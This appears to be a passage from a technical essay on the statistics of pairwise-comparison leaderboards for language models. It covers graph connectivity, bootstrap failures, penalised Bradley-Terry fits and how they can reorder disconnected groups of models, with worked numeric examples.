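A single number, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Laplacian, measures how nearly the whole graph falls apart. Suppose we shift each model's score by an amount xᵢ, where the shifts sum to zero and their squares sum to 1. Near the peak, the log-likelihood falls by about half of

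Σ (information between i and j) × (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

summed over all pairs. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the lowest value this sum can take. If the graph has two separate parts, we can shift one against the other at no cost, so λ₂ is zero. If only a few battles join the parts, λ₂ is small. The variance of any gap is at most 2/λ₂.

An undefeated model has the same effect. As its fitted chance of winning approaches 1, the information from its battles approaches zero, and so does λ₂ at the fitted scores.

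Two designs with the same number of votes can have very different values of λ₂. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) describes a test with votes on the 30 most-compared models in LMArena's data. Both designs started from a random graph in which each model had ten comparisons. One design then added comparisons only within ten fixed groups of three models, while the other added random comparisons across all 30. At 1,650 comparisons, an average of 110 per model, the median λ₂ was 8.0 for the first design and 95.0 for the second.

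Sparse designs, which compare only some pairs of models, are less of a problem when they use more than the minimum number of pairs. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a test that kept the number of comparisons fixed but spread them over fewer pairs. With 4.4% of the pairs, the fewest that could link every model, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.613. It rose quickly above 0.8 as the test added more pairs.

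### A guarantee for any graph

Bong and Rinaldo used λ₂ to predict whether votes will meet Ford's condition. Their theorem covers every comparison graph and allows near-certain wins, which most earlier work ruled out. If λ₂, calculated from the true scores of n models, is at least 2 log n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n. For 427 models, the chance of failure is at most 9.7% if λ₂ is at least 12.1. The theorem assumes that the list of battles is fixed in advance, the results are independent and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the true win probabilities.

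Such a guarantee comes from bounding the chance that any group of models stays undefeated by outsiders. To stay undefeated, a group must win every battle against them. The chance P of winning one battle is at most exp(−P(1 − P)), so the chance of winning them all is at most exp(−I), where I is the total information in those battles. When λ₂ is large, the battles across every possible split of the models contain a lot of information in total. Each group's chance of staying undefeated is then small enough that the sum over all possible groups is also small.

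### Arenas choose their pairs

Real arenas do not meet these assumptions exactly. Fang and colleagues point out that the theory usually treats the choice of pairs as independent of the models' strengths. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that Chatbot Arena changed its selection weights as models came and went. Models that were never on the site together had no chance of being paired, whereas Han and colleagues assume that every pair has a positive chance and that these chances are all of the same order.

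Han, Tang and Xu allow a wider range of chances, but their theorem describes only the limit as the number of models, n, grows. In the balanced case, it requires (log n)⁸/(np) to shrink to zero. With 427 models, this quantity is still above 4,000 even if every pair has met, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a leaderboard of that size.

Bong and Rinaldo's theorem applies to any fixed list of battles, even one with many missing pairs. It does not cover an arena that uses its current estimates to pick each battle, a case they leave for future work. Many arenas have reason to pick battles this way, because votes on close matches are the most informative.

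But close matches can leave the top and bottom of the list poorly connected. Bong and Rinaldo show that if each model meets only opponents within W places of it in the ranking, the connectivity of the graph for a fixed number of battles is roughly proportional to W², so halving W divides it by about four. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a simulation with Chatbot Arena votes. When the simulation allowed battles only between models with very similar scores, many models had too few comparison paths to the rest. A looser limit made the overall ranking more stable.

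The theory also assumes that each pair's chances stay the same over time. Chen and colleagues studied votes between models that had not changed, and found no trend during 2024 in the stronger model's share of decisive votes. But the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. If a leaderboard counts those votes as ties, this rise will shrink the fitted gap between two unchanged models.

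### Two groups joined by one pair

Suppose the models form two groups, each with millions of votes inside it, and the only battles between the groups are m battles between A in one group and C in the other. If the two are evenly matched, those battles have a total information of m/4. The standard error of the gap between A and C is therefore

√(4/m)

No other path joins the groups, so votes inside them cannot reduce this error. An uneven link is worse, because each battle carries less information and the favourite is more likely to win them all:

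| Battles on the link | Standard error, even match | All go one way, even match | Standard error, 90–10 match | All go one way, 90–10 match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 points | 0.2% | 183 points | 35% |
| 100 | 35 points | practically 0 | 58 points | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 11 points | practically 0 | 18 points | practically 0 |

Every gap between a model in one group and a model in the other has at least this much error, because only the battles between A and C link the two groups. If the ten battles split 6–4 instead of 5–5, A's whole group moves up by 70 points relative to C's. With 1,000 battles, a split of 501–499 instead of 500–500 moves it by less than one point. Reweighting the votes does not reduce the error, because multiplying all the votes on the link by the same factor leaves the fitted gap unchanged.

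The example also shows how cautious Bong and Rinaldo's guarantee is. With 213 models in each group, λ₂ reaches the required level only if the link has more than 5,000 even battles, yet a link with ten even battles fails only about once in 500 times. The guarantee is so cautious because it must cover every way a graph could split, while this graph has only one likely way to split.

Real evaluations can depend on such links. *GraphForge* (2026), a project on training AI agents for workplace tasks, left one version of Claude Opus 4.8 out of its main results table but kept it in the fit. Without that version, the comparison graph would have split into disconnected parts, so the score gaps between those parts depend on its battles.

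### When resampled votes have no finite fit

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in a leaderboard's scores. It draws N votes at random, with replacement, from the N recorded votes and refits the scores. It repeats this many times and uses the spread of the refitted scores as an interval.

A bootstrap resample draws N votes with replacement from the original N, so it omits any particular vote with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is about 1/e, or 37%, when N is large. If the win graph is strongly connected only because of one recorded win, about 37% of resamples lack that win and have no finite estimate.

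If k wins hold the graph together and any one of them would be enough, the share of resamples with no finite estimate is about exp(−k), or 14% for two wins, 5% for three and 1.8% for four. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the resamples at each end, so with three wins or fewer, one end of the interval for the affected gap is infinite. A program that prints a finite number there has stopped its calculation early, added a penalty or discarded the failed resamples, which are the ones with the largest gap.

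If a model is undefeated in the recorded votes, every resample fails, because resampling cannot create a loss.

Some programs resample the results separately for each pair, as *GraphForge* did 10,000 times. This keeps every line of the comparison graph, but it can still lose an arrow. If one model won only one of its 20 battles against another, about 36% of resamples omit that win.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the bootstrap with the sandwich estimator, a formula that calculates standard errors from a single fit. In a replay of 213,576 votes, the sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and they became narrower in large ones, so the team adopted them.

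Calculating standard errors with a formula avoids failed resamples but can hide how fragile a link between two groups of models is. Suppose A has beaten C 999 times and lost once, and no other battles connect A's group to C's. The fitted gap between A and C is about 1,200 points, with a standard error of about 174. The usual 95% interval then extends about 340 points either way, even though removing A's one loss would make the gap infinite.

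### Choosing battles to reduce uncertainty

Chiang and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing which pair should meet next. It makes each pair's chance of selection proportional to

√(s/n) − √(s/(n + 1))

where n is now the number of battles the pair has had, and s is the estimated variance used for its win rate. The difference is the amount by which one more battle would narrow the uncertainty about that win rate.

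The rule strongly favours pairs with few votes. If two pairs have the same s, a pair with 10 battles is about 930 times as likely to be chosen next as a pair with 1,000. A pair that weakly links two groups would therefore get many more votes, provided both of its models were still available.

To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues simulated votes from scores fitted to the 213,576 real ones. Estimating the win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random selection, or 54% more. Estimating the Bradley-Terry scores took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random selection, or 5% more. The smaller gain makes sense because each score draws on both direct and indirect comparisons.

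The rule has two weaknesses for links between groups. First, it treats each pair separately, so if s is the same, it gives a pair with 10 battles inside a well-connected group the same priority as the only pair joining two groups. Second, if the model listed first in a pair has won every battle so far, the estimated variance is zero and so is the pair's chance of meeting again, even though a single loss by that model might add a link the win graph is missing. Setting a minimum chance for every pair, which the paper's theory already assumes, would solve the second problem.

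A sampling rule based on the whole graph could deal with the first. Osting (2012) showed in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* that, for a related least-squares ranking, choosing the most informative comparisons amounts, under certain assumptions, to making λ₂ large. On a set of film ratings, adding a few well-chosen comparisons greatly increased the information. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* suggests graph-aware sampling as future work for arenas that keep adding models. But no sampling rule can strengthen a link once all the models on one side of it have left the site.

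## How penalties fill the gaps, and how they set the order

A penalty is a term added to the fit that grows as the scores spread out. With a suitable penalty, the fit has a finite solution even when Ford's condition fails, so the program can rank every model.

### The ridge penalty

The ridge penalty subtracts the sum of the squared scores, so the program maximises

log-likelihood − λ × Σ θᵢ²

where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses.

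If N is the number of votes, any scores whose squares add up to more than N × ln 2/λ do worse than scores of zero, because the penalty outweighs any gain in the log-likelihood. The search can therefore be limited to a bounded range, as in the proof of Ford's theorem, so a best fit exists. It is unique because the squared term bends downwards in every direction. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove existence and uniqueness for a broad family of statistical models and any set of comparisons in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. They also prove that a better result for an AI model never lowers its score.

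The ridge penalty also determines the common shift. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, but the sum of squared scores is smallest when the scores average zero.

Without a penalty, each model's expected wins equal its observed wins. With ridge, the condition becomes

observed wins − expected wins = 2λθᵢ

A model with a positive score has therefore won more battles than the fit says it should have. Suppose two models have met only each other, and one won all five battles:

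| λ | Winner's lead in Arena points | Fitted chance of winning again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 490 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 810 | 99% |

The votes are the same in every row. They show which model is better, but the size of the lead depends almost entirely on λ.

### Imaginary battles

Glickman describes two penalties that work by adding imaginary results to the votes, which makes their strength easier to judge.

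With pseudo-games, every pair of models gets δ extra wins in each direction, whether or not the two have met. δ can be a fraction. The program maximises

log-likelihood + δ × Σ log[pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

where pᵢⱼ is the fitted chance that i beats j and the sum runs over all pairs. The win graph now has arrows both ways between every two models, so Ford's theorem guarantees finite scores. The common shift remains free, because the extra term depends only on differences between scores, and the analyst still has to choose a zero point.

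The phantom player is an imaginary opponent with a fixed score of zero. Every real model gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it:

log-likelihood + ρ × Σ [θᵢ − 2 log(1 + exp θᵢ)]

The phantom links all the models in both directions, which makes the scores finite. Its own score is fixed, so the other scores can no longer all shift by the same amount without changing the fit. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) describes a 1993 rating method that already gave each team half a win and half a loss against a fictitious team.

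When the scores are close together, both penalties behave like ridge. For a small gap d between two models,

log[p(1 − p)] ≈ −2 log 2 − d²/4

If the scores of J models sum to zero, the squared gaps over all pairs add up to J × Σθᵢ². Pseudo-games therefore act like a ridge penalty with λ ≈ δJ/4. The phantom player involves only each model's gap to zero, so it acts like a ridge penalty with λ ≈ ρ/4. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 is about as strong as adding four wins and four losses per model against an average opponent. A penalty of that size hardly affects a model with 1,000 votes but strongly affects one with ten.

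Because of the factor J, the effect of δ depends on the number of models. To choose δ, Glickman suggests asking how likely a model should be to win again after winning its only battle. With two models, the answer is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so δ = 0.5 gives 75%. But each model also plays pseudo-games against every other model, which pull it towards the average. Adding a third model with no votes lowers the 75% to 70%. With 427 models it is 50.2%, so the real vote has almost no effect. Whelan proposes a test for any such method, which is that adding a model shouldn't change what the method assumes about the others. Ridge and the phantom player pass this test, but pseudo-games fail it.

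Ridge and the phantom player differ when scores are far from zero. Ridge pulls a score θ toward zero with strength 2λθ, which grows without limit. The phantom's pull levels off at ρ, because a model with a very high score can fall short of its expected wins against the phantom by at most ρ. The phantom therefore holds back an undefeated model's score less than ridge does, even when ρ = 4λ, which makes the two pulls equally strong near zero.

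### Adding wins only where models have met

Conner and Grant proposed pseudo-games in 2000, writing ε for the number of added wins. Yan objects that the size of ε can change the ranking, and gives an example with four models, here called W, X, Y and Z. W beat X 2–1, Z beat Y 2–1, and W beat Z in their only battle. No other pairs met. These votes put W and X above Y and Z, because W beat Z and neither Y nor Z beat W or X. With ε = 0.1, Conner and Grant's method gives the order W, X, Z, Y. With ε = 0.5, it gives W, Z, X, Y, which contradicts the votes.

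Yan's remedy is to add ε wins each way only to pairs that have met:

new wins of i over j = wᵢⱼ + ε if i and j have met, and 0 if they have not

Every pair that has met then has wins in both directions, so the scores are finite if the comparison graph is connected. They are still determined only up to a common shift. In the example, X's strength relative to W is (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), and Z's is ε/(1 + ε). The first fraction is larger for every positive ε, so X always ranks above Z.

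If the comparison graph has separate groups, this method gives no unique answer. Yan considers this correct because there is "no basis" for ranking members of one group against members of another.

David Firth's bias reduction, published in 1993, has the same limit. Firth designed it to remove most of the systematic error of maximum likelihood in small samples, and finite scores came as a by-product. The program maximises

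log-likelihood + ½ × log det I(θ)

where I(θ) is the Fisher information matrix with one model's row and column removed. That model's score has to be set to zero, because the penalty does not fix the common shift.

A theorem about graphs explains why the scores stay finite. The determinant is a sum over all the ways to link every model with as few lines as possible, where each term is the product of the information on the lines used. If the scores spread out without limit, at least one gap in the list grows without limit, and every way of linking the models has to cross it. The information on the lines across that gap approaches zero, so the determinant does too, and its logarithm falls to minus infinity. If the comparison graph is disconnected, no set of lines links all the models, so the determinant is zero for all scores and the method has nothing to maximise.

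*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives a general proof that the penalty keeps estimates finite. The proof requires the regression table to have full rank, which for Bradley-Terry means a connected comparison graph. The paper's example is the 2014–15 basketball season, when the Philadelphia 76ers lost their first 17 games. A standard program put the 76ers' score at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers were no evidence that the Spurs were better, although the Spurs had won 13 of 17. Firth's method gave a finite score and a usable standard error.

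Firth's penalty is also equivalent to adding imaginary battles, each counted as half a win for each side. Their total is always one less than the number of models, or 426 for a list of 427. A line that is the only link between two parts of the graph gets one full battle, and a line with many routes around it gets much less. If D has beaten C 5–0 and met nobody else, the record becomes 5.5–0.5, and D's lead is ln 11, or 417 points. With plenty of data, the penalty hardly matters. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a software package guide on CRAN, reports changes equivalent to less than one Arena point in an example on citations between four statistics journals.

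### Penalties as prior beliefs

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the scores before any votes, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The scores that maximise this product are the same as the penalised best fit with the logarithm of the prior as the penalty.

The ridge penalty corresponds to assuming that each score is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ). Setting λ = 1 amounts to assuming that models typically lie within about 123 Arena points of the average, and λ = 0.01 widens that to about 1,230. Papers define λ differently. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) multiplies the penalty by 1/2, so its λ is twice the λ used here for the same penalty strength.

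The phantom player corresponds to independent priors with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Firth's penalty corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, which, unlike the others, depends on which pairs of models were compared and how often.

Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, developed faster methods for Bayesian fits. As Yan describes their approach, it gives each strength πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) a gamma distribution, which adds

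Σ [(d − 1) log πᵢ − bπᵢ]

to the log-likelihood. If d is above 1 and b is above zero, the first part rules out strengths near zero and the second rules out very large ones, so the scores are finite. The term also fixes the common shift. But it can change the order too. For the votes between W, X, Y and Z, Yan found X above Z with d = 1.5 and Z above X with d = 2.

Priors on strengths can also treat wins and losses differently. Whelan shows this for the Dirichlet distribution, which is closely related to the gamma prior. Reversing every result should reverse the ranking, but under this prior it might not.

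### Groups that never met come out equal

Suppose the comparison graph has two separate groups. Under ridge, each model's observed wins minus its expected wins equals 2λ times its score. Add this up over one group. Every battle was between two members, so it contributes one observed win and one expected win, and the left side is zero. Therefore

Σ θᵢ over the group = 0

Fageot and colleagues prove that the scores sum to zero over all the models. When the models form separate groups, the ridge fit splits into a separate problem for each group, so the scores also sum to zero within each group.

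The fit thus gives both groups the same average score, whatever their quality. Suppose the true scores are 3 and 2 in one group and −2 and −3 in the other. With many votes and a weak penalty, the fitted scores will be close to 0.5 and −0.5 in both groups. The model whose true score is 2 is then ranked 174 points below the one whose true score is −2, when it should be 695 points above. More votes within the groups don't correct this error, because they only move the fitted scores closer to 0.5 and −0.5.

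The other penalties make similar assumptions, but they define equality differently:

| Method | What it assumes about groups that never met |
|---|---|
| Ridge, or a normal prior | Each group has an average score of zero |
| Pseudo-games between all pairs | Each group would win half its battles against the others if every pair met equally often |
| Phantom player | Each group would win half its battles against the phantom |
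| Gamma prior | Each group has the same average strength |
| Yan's added wins, Firth's penalty | Nothing, and the method gives no unique fit |

These differences can change which model comes first. Suppose one group is a trio whose leader is 3 log-odds units ahead of two equal models, and the other is a pair with a gap of 4.2. As the penalty becomes very weak, ridge puts the pair's leader first by 17 Arena points, while the phantom player and the gamma prior put the trio's leader first, by 11 and 57 points. All three fit the recorded votes equally well.

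A full Bayesian analysis would at least show the uncertainty. Under a normal prior, votes within the groups carry no information about the gap between the groups' averages, so the final distribution for that gap is the same as the prior one. But this prior can be far too confident, because it treats all the models as independent draws from the same distribution, so large groups are expected to have nearly equal averages. For two groups of 100 models and λ = 1, it gives a 95% chance that the averages differ by less than 34 points. That makes little sense if one group is two years older.

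The same assumption also shrinks the gap between groups that have only a few battles between them. Suppose each of two groups has 100 equally good models, and one group won 90 of the 100 battles between them, spread evenly over the models. Without a penalty, the gap is 382 points. With λ = 0.01 it is 346, and with λ = 1 it is only 56, because the penalty applies to all 200 scores and only 100 votes support moving them away from zero.

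### The starting point as a hidden penalty

Even with the penalty turned off, an ordinary fitting program can give almost the same answer, so the problem remains. Gradient ascent starts from a set of scores and repeatedly changes each one in proportion to the slope of the log-likelihood. The slope for a model is its observed wins minus its expected wins. By the argument above, these slopes sum to zero within a separate group, whatever the current scores are, so each step leaves the group's total score unchanged. If all the scores start at zero, every group still averages zero at the end.

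L-BFGS, a widely used faster method, has the same property. In its standard form, each step is a weighted sum of the current gradient, recent steps and recent changes in the gradient, with the same weights for every model. Each of these terms sums to zero within a group, so the step does too.

When each group is strongly connected, the result equals the limit of the ridge estimate as λ approaches zero. If the program started from last month's scores instead, each group would keep its average score from last month.

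The choice of algorithm can also affect the gap between models that no battles connect. Suppose A beat B 3–1 and C beat D 60–40, with no battles between the pairs. Gradient ascent from equal scores preserves each pair's total score and puts A 60 points above C. Zermelo's method, started from equal strengths, preserves each pair's total strength instead and puts A 39 points above C. Methods that scale each model's steps separately, such as Adam, need not preserve either total.

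### Two reversals

Now fit these votes with ridge. Within each pair the two scores are equal and opposite, so A's score x and C's score y must satisfy

3 − 4/(1 + exp(−2x)) = 2λx

60 − 100/(1 + exp(−2y)) = 2λy

| λ | A | C | Higher model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.55 | 0.20 | A, by 60 points |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | A, by 49 points |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | A, by 10 points |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | C, by 15 points |

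At λ = 1, for instance, A's expected wins are 2.49. The shortfall from 3 is 0.51, which is twice A's score of 0.25. The order changes at λ ≈ 1.65.

A weak penalty ranks A first because A won 75% of its battles and C won 60%. A strong penalty pulls A's score down faster because A has only four votes. As λ becomes very large, each model's score approaches its surplus of wins over losses divided by 4λ, so C, with a surplus of 20, ranks above A, with a surplus of 2. Neither order is based on evidence about A against C. The same votes could occur if D were much stronger than B and C were far better than A.

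A reversal can also happen when the comparison graph is connected. Suppose a new model, U, has beaten a weak model ten times out of ten and has met nobody else. The weak model has a score of −2, and another model, S, has a score of 1.5. Both have so many other votes that we can treat their scores as fixed. U's score then satisfies

10/(1 + exp(θ + 2)) = 2λθ

| λ | U under ridge | U with a phantom player, ρ = 4λ |
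|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.08 | 3.57 |

As λ decreases, ridge moves U from 189 points below S to 275 points above it, with U passing S at λ ≈ 0.098. At λ = 0.1, ridge puts U just below S, while the phantom-player penalty of matching strength puts U above S.

Without a penalty, U's score is infinite and U ranks first, but its ten wins are weak evidence for that rank. A model with a score of 0.41 would win all ten battles 42% of the time, a model as good as S 74% of the time, and a model with a score of 3.08 94% of the time. The votes are compatible with all three, so whether U ranks above S depends on λ.

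Penalties can change the order even when maximum likelihood works well. Glickman fitted the 2025 Major League Baseball season, with 30 teams and 2,430 games. The ordinary fit put the Toronto Blue Jays just above the Philadelphia Phillies, at 0.347 and 0.344. Ridge, pseudo-games and the phantom player all put Philadelphia above Toronto. This is probably because teams face different schedules, and a strong penalty gives less credit for difficult opponents as it moves the ranking towards wins minus losses. Glickman concludes that the penalties did not substantially change the results, which is fair for a gap of 0.003, but a gap that small can decide which model is listed first on a leaderboard.

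### When the order is robust

Yan, by contrast, reports rankings that stay the same as ε changes. For the votes between W, X, Y and Z, values of ε from 0.001 to 2 all gave the same order. The order also stayed the same across several values of ε in an example with ten models and in another with five. Yan conjectures that ε does not affect the order whenever the comparison graph is connected, and recommends values of ε below 1.

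Yan proves that the method preserves the order when the data are balanced, meaning that every pair has met equally often. The order then follows total wins, and the method adds the same number of wins to every model. Ridge also preserves the order in this case. Each model's wins equal its expected wins plus 2λθ, and with a balanced schedule that sum always rises with θ, so a model with more wins has a higher θ.

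The conjecture fails for unbalanced data. Suppose P has beaten R in their only battle and Q has beaten R 9–1, with no other votes. After adding ε, the odds of beating R are (1 + ε)/ε for P and (9 + ε)/(1 + ε) for Q, which are equal at ε = 1/7. With ε = 0.1, the odds are 11 to 1 for P and about 8 to 1 for Q, so P ranks above Q. With ε = 0.5, they are 3 to 1 for P and about 6 to 1 for Q, so Q ranks above P.

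Yan also states that if Ford's condition already holds, the added wins leave the ranking unchanged. This is true if no scores are tied and ε is small enough, but a larger ε can change the ranking. Suppose P's record against R is 3–1 and Q's is 60–40. The win graph is strongly connected, and P ranks first without a penalty, but Q ranks first once ε exceeds 10/3.

When the votes determine an order, either through finite scores or through a one-way path of wins, any of these penalties will reproduce it if the penalty is weak enough. How weak it must be depends on the votes. For example, U ranks above S only if λ is below 0.098.

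When there is no path between two models in either direction, even the weakest penalty imposes an order that the votes don't determine. This can happen even when the comparison graph is connected. In the earlier example with five models, A and E had each beaten one member of the pair C and D, and the votes left A's rank against E open. If A has beaten C fifty times and E has beaten D once, Yan's method puts A above E for every ε, by about 680 points when ε is tiny. But that order comes from treating fifty wins and one win as different distances above a common opponent, while maximum likelihood makes both distances infinite.

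### Choosing the size of the penalty

The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which tests how well each value predicts votes not used in the fit. Stanford's course notes *Bradley-Terry models* give the standard procedure, which is to divide the data at random into ten parts, fit the model to nine of them for many values of λ, and measure the prediction error on the tenth. This is repeated until each part has been left out once, and the λ with the smallest total error is chosen. For votes, Glickman measures the error by the log-likelihood of the held-out results, without the penalty.

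In the baseball data, cross-validation chose δ = 1.26 and ρ = 40. The approximations above convert these to λ ≈ 9.4 and λ ≈ 10, so the two methods agree closely. With ρ = 40, each team has 80 imaginary games alongside its 162 real ones. The fitted chance that the top team, the Milwaukee Brewers, would beat the bottom team, the Colorado Rockies, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%.

Shrinking scores this way improves predictions. Varin and Firth tested it on 28 seasons of English Premier League football, fitting the early results of each season and predicting the rest. After ten or fifteen weeks, maximum likelihood often predicted worse than a forecast that ignored the teams' strengths. Firth's bias reduction did better than maximum likelihood in every season, and a tuned ridge penalty typically did better still. Varin and Firth also found in simulations that predicting well from small samples required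 considerably more shrinkage than bias reduction provides.

Varin and Firth also found a way to choose the penalty without refitting. It looks at pairs of battles that share a model and counts how often that model got the same result in both. If all models were equally good, the results would match half the time, and the more the models differ, the more often they match. With c matches and d mismatches, the estimate is

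τ = (c − d)/(c + d)

λ = (1 − 2 sin(πτ/2))/sin(πτ/2)

in the authors' convention, for a model that replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a normal one. If 60% of the results match, τ is 0.2 and λ is 1.24, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.9 between the models' scores on that scale. In simulations, this shortcut predicted almost exactly as well as cross-validation.

Neither method can determine the order of groups that never met. With no votes between two groups, every held-out vote compares models within the same group. Moving a whole group up or down doesn't change the predictions for those votes, so the test gives the same error for both orders. The count of matching results also provides no information about the order between groups, because two battles that share a model always lie in the same group.

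Cross-validation will still choose a λ, and that choice also sets the order between the groups. In the first reversal, it chooses λ by how well each value predicts the votes between A and B and between C and D. Whether the chosen λ is above or below 1.65 determines whether A ranks above C, even though none of those votes provides evidence about that order.

An undefeated model causes a related difficulty. All of U's held-out votes are wins over the weak model, and a smaller λ always predicts them better, so cross-validation on these votes alone would choose the smallest λ tested. Stanford warns that an error curve that only rises or only falls suggests the best value lies outside the range tested, but here no range of positive values contains a best λ. If the program instead tunes one λ for the whole leaderboard, the votes on other models determine where U ranks relative to S.

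Glickman advises choosing the held-out data to suit the purpose of the fit. Holding out individual games tests predictions for teams with many other results, while holding out all the games of selected teams is a stricter test of predictions for newcomers. If an arena has some battles between two groups, it could hold out all of them to test how well the penalty fills the gap.

Glickman also recommends comparing the results of ridge, pseudo-games and the phantom player, and treats agreement as a sign that a conclusion is robust. This is reasonable when the votes link the models well. But for groups of models that were never compared with each other, the three methods will often agree because they all assume the groups are about equal.

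## Simulated arenas: separated groups, retired models and changing prompts

If no votes compare models in one group with models in another, a fitting program usually gives both groups the same average score, because of either a penalty or its starting point. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulates how separated groups can affect a ranking, and how retiring a model while the prompts are changing can affect it. The paper is a broad critique of Chatbot Arena, and most of its authors work at Cohere, an AI company that has submitted models to the site. In a simulation, the researchers set each model's strength, so they can check the fitted order against the true order.

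### Seven models and five pairs

Singh and colleagues gave seven models true ratings of 1,450 (A), 1,390 (B), 1,250 (C), 1,200 (D), 1,150 (F), 1,101 (E) and 1,000 (G). They drew 2,000 battles at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, with no ties, and fitted the results with Arena's code.

The seven models were compared under two schedules. In the dense schedule, all 21 pairs met between 77 and 117 times each, and the fit put all seven models in the right order. In the restricted schedule, only some pairs met, and the fitted order was A, B, C, F, D, G, E, which wrongly places F above D and G above E.

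Singh and colleagues describe the restricted graph as both sparse and disconnected. A sparse graph can still determine every score, but their win counts show that this one was disconnected. The five records they report, 291–116, 81–362, 153–273, 32–255 and 171–266, account for all 2,000 battles, so no other pair met, and linking seven models takes at least six pairs.

Singh and colleagues identify the 266–171 record as A against B. The true ratings suggest which models produced the other four:

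| Pair | Record | Gap implied by the record | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 266–171 | 77 points | 60 |
| B and E | 255–32 | 361 points | 289 |
| D and E | 273–153 | 101 points | 99 |
| C and G | 362–81 | 260 points | 250 |
| F and G | 291–116 | 160 points | 150 |

These pairs split the models into two groups, with A, B, D and E in one and C, F and G in the other. The votes determine the gaps inside each group. If we then give both groups an average of zero, we get these scores:

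| Model | Group | True rating | Score in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 1,450 | 213 |
| B | First | 1,390 | 136 |
| C | Second | 1,250 | 120 |
| F | Second | 1,150 | 20 |
| D | First | 1,200 | −124 |
| G | Second | 1,000 | −140 |
| E | First | 1,101 | −225 |

This is the published order. The 255–32 record could also fit A against E, where the true gap is 349 points, but C would then rank above B, which does not match the published order.

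The true ratings average 1,285 in the first group and 1,133 in the second. Setting the two averages equal removes this 152-point difference. D's true lead over F is 50 points and E's true lead over G is 101, both less than 152, so D falls behind F and E falls behind G. More battles between the same five pairs would not help. With unlimited votes, F would lead D by 102 points, G would lead E by 51, and C would also pass B, by 12.

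### Why sparseness is not the cause

If the 2,000 battles had instead been split among six pairs, with each model facing only its neighbours in the true order, 15 of the 21 pairs would still have no battles, but the graph would be a single chain linking all seven models. The standard error of the gap between neighbours would be about 20 points, slightly less than in the dense schedule, and the fit would rank all seven models correctly about 98% of the time.

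Two players who have never met can be compared through a chain of opponents, even if they have no opponent in common. In the simulated chain, A and G are six steps apart and share no opponent, but the standard error of the gap between them is about 50 points, on a true gap of 450. Singh and colleagues are therefore too strict when they treat a shared opponent as necessary in their chess example.

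The restricted schedule needed enough battles between one more pair of models, one from each group. A single battle between D and F would have made things worse. If D had won, the best fit would have put A, B, D and E infinitely far above the other three, and if F had won, infinitely far below. A hundred battles between D and F would have given an estimate of their gap with a standard error of 35 points, and every other gap between the groups would have followed from it.

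Singh and colleagues also write that no maximum likelihood estimate exists when two groups have never met. In the restricted schedule an estimate does exist, because both models in every pair that met won at least 32 battles, but it is not unique. Arena's code returned one of infinitely many best fits. Shifting the scores of C, F and G by the same amount leaves the fit to the votes unchanged. Lowering them by 152 points puts all seven models in the right order, while raising them by 100 points puts C first.

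A different program could therefore produce a different order from the same votes. According to LMArena's *arena rank*, the company no longer maintains the code that both simulations used and has replaced it with a new package.

### Three models in a circle

In a strongly connected graph the estimate is unique, but the order can still depend on which models were compared with each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three results.

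Such a circle can arise even if the models have a clear order on every kind of prompt. Suppose visitors send three kinds of prompt equally often. The models rank A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third, and the higher-ranked model in each battle wins 80% of the time. A ranks above B on two of the three kinds, so it wins (80 + 20 + 80)/3 = 60% of their battles. By the same calculation, B wins 60% of its battles against C, and C wins 60% of its battles against A.

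If each pair meets 1,000 times, every model wins 1,000 of its 2,000 battles and all three tie. Now let C and A meet only 100 times. A wins 640 of its 1,100 battles, B wins 1,000 of 2,000 and C wins 460 of 1,100. If B's score is zero, A's score is x and C's is −x, where

1000/(1 + exp(−x)) + 100/(1 + exp(−2x)) = 640

The solution is x ≈ 0.303, which puts A about 53 Arena points above B and B about 53 above C. A is therefore 105 points above C, even though C usually beats it. The fit predicts that A would win 65 of their 100 battles, but A won 40.

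A ranks first because its losses to C have become rare, while B's losses to A and C's losses to B still count in full. Changing only the schedule changes the order of the same three models. If A and B seldom meet, the order is B, C, A. If B and C seldom meet, it is C, A, B.

The size of the lead also depends on the schedule. Here A and B, and B and C, meet 1,000 times each:

| Battles between C and A | A's lead over B, and B's over C | Order |
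|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 points | A, B, C |
| 100 | 53 points | A, B, C |
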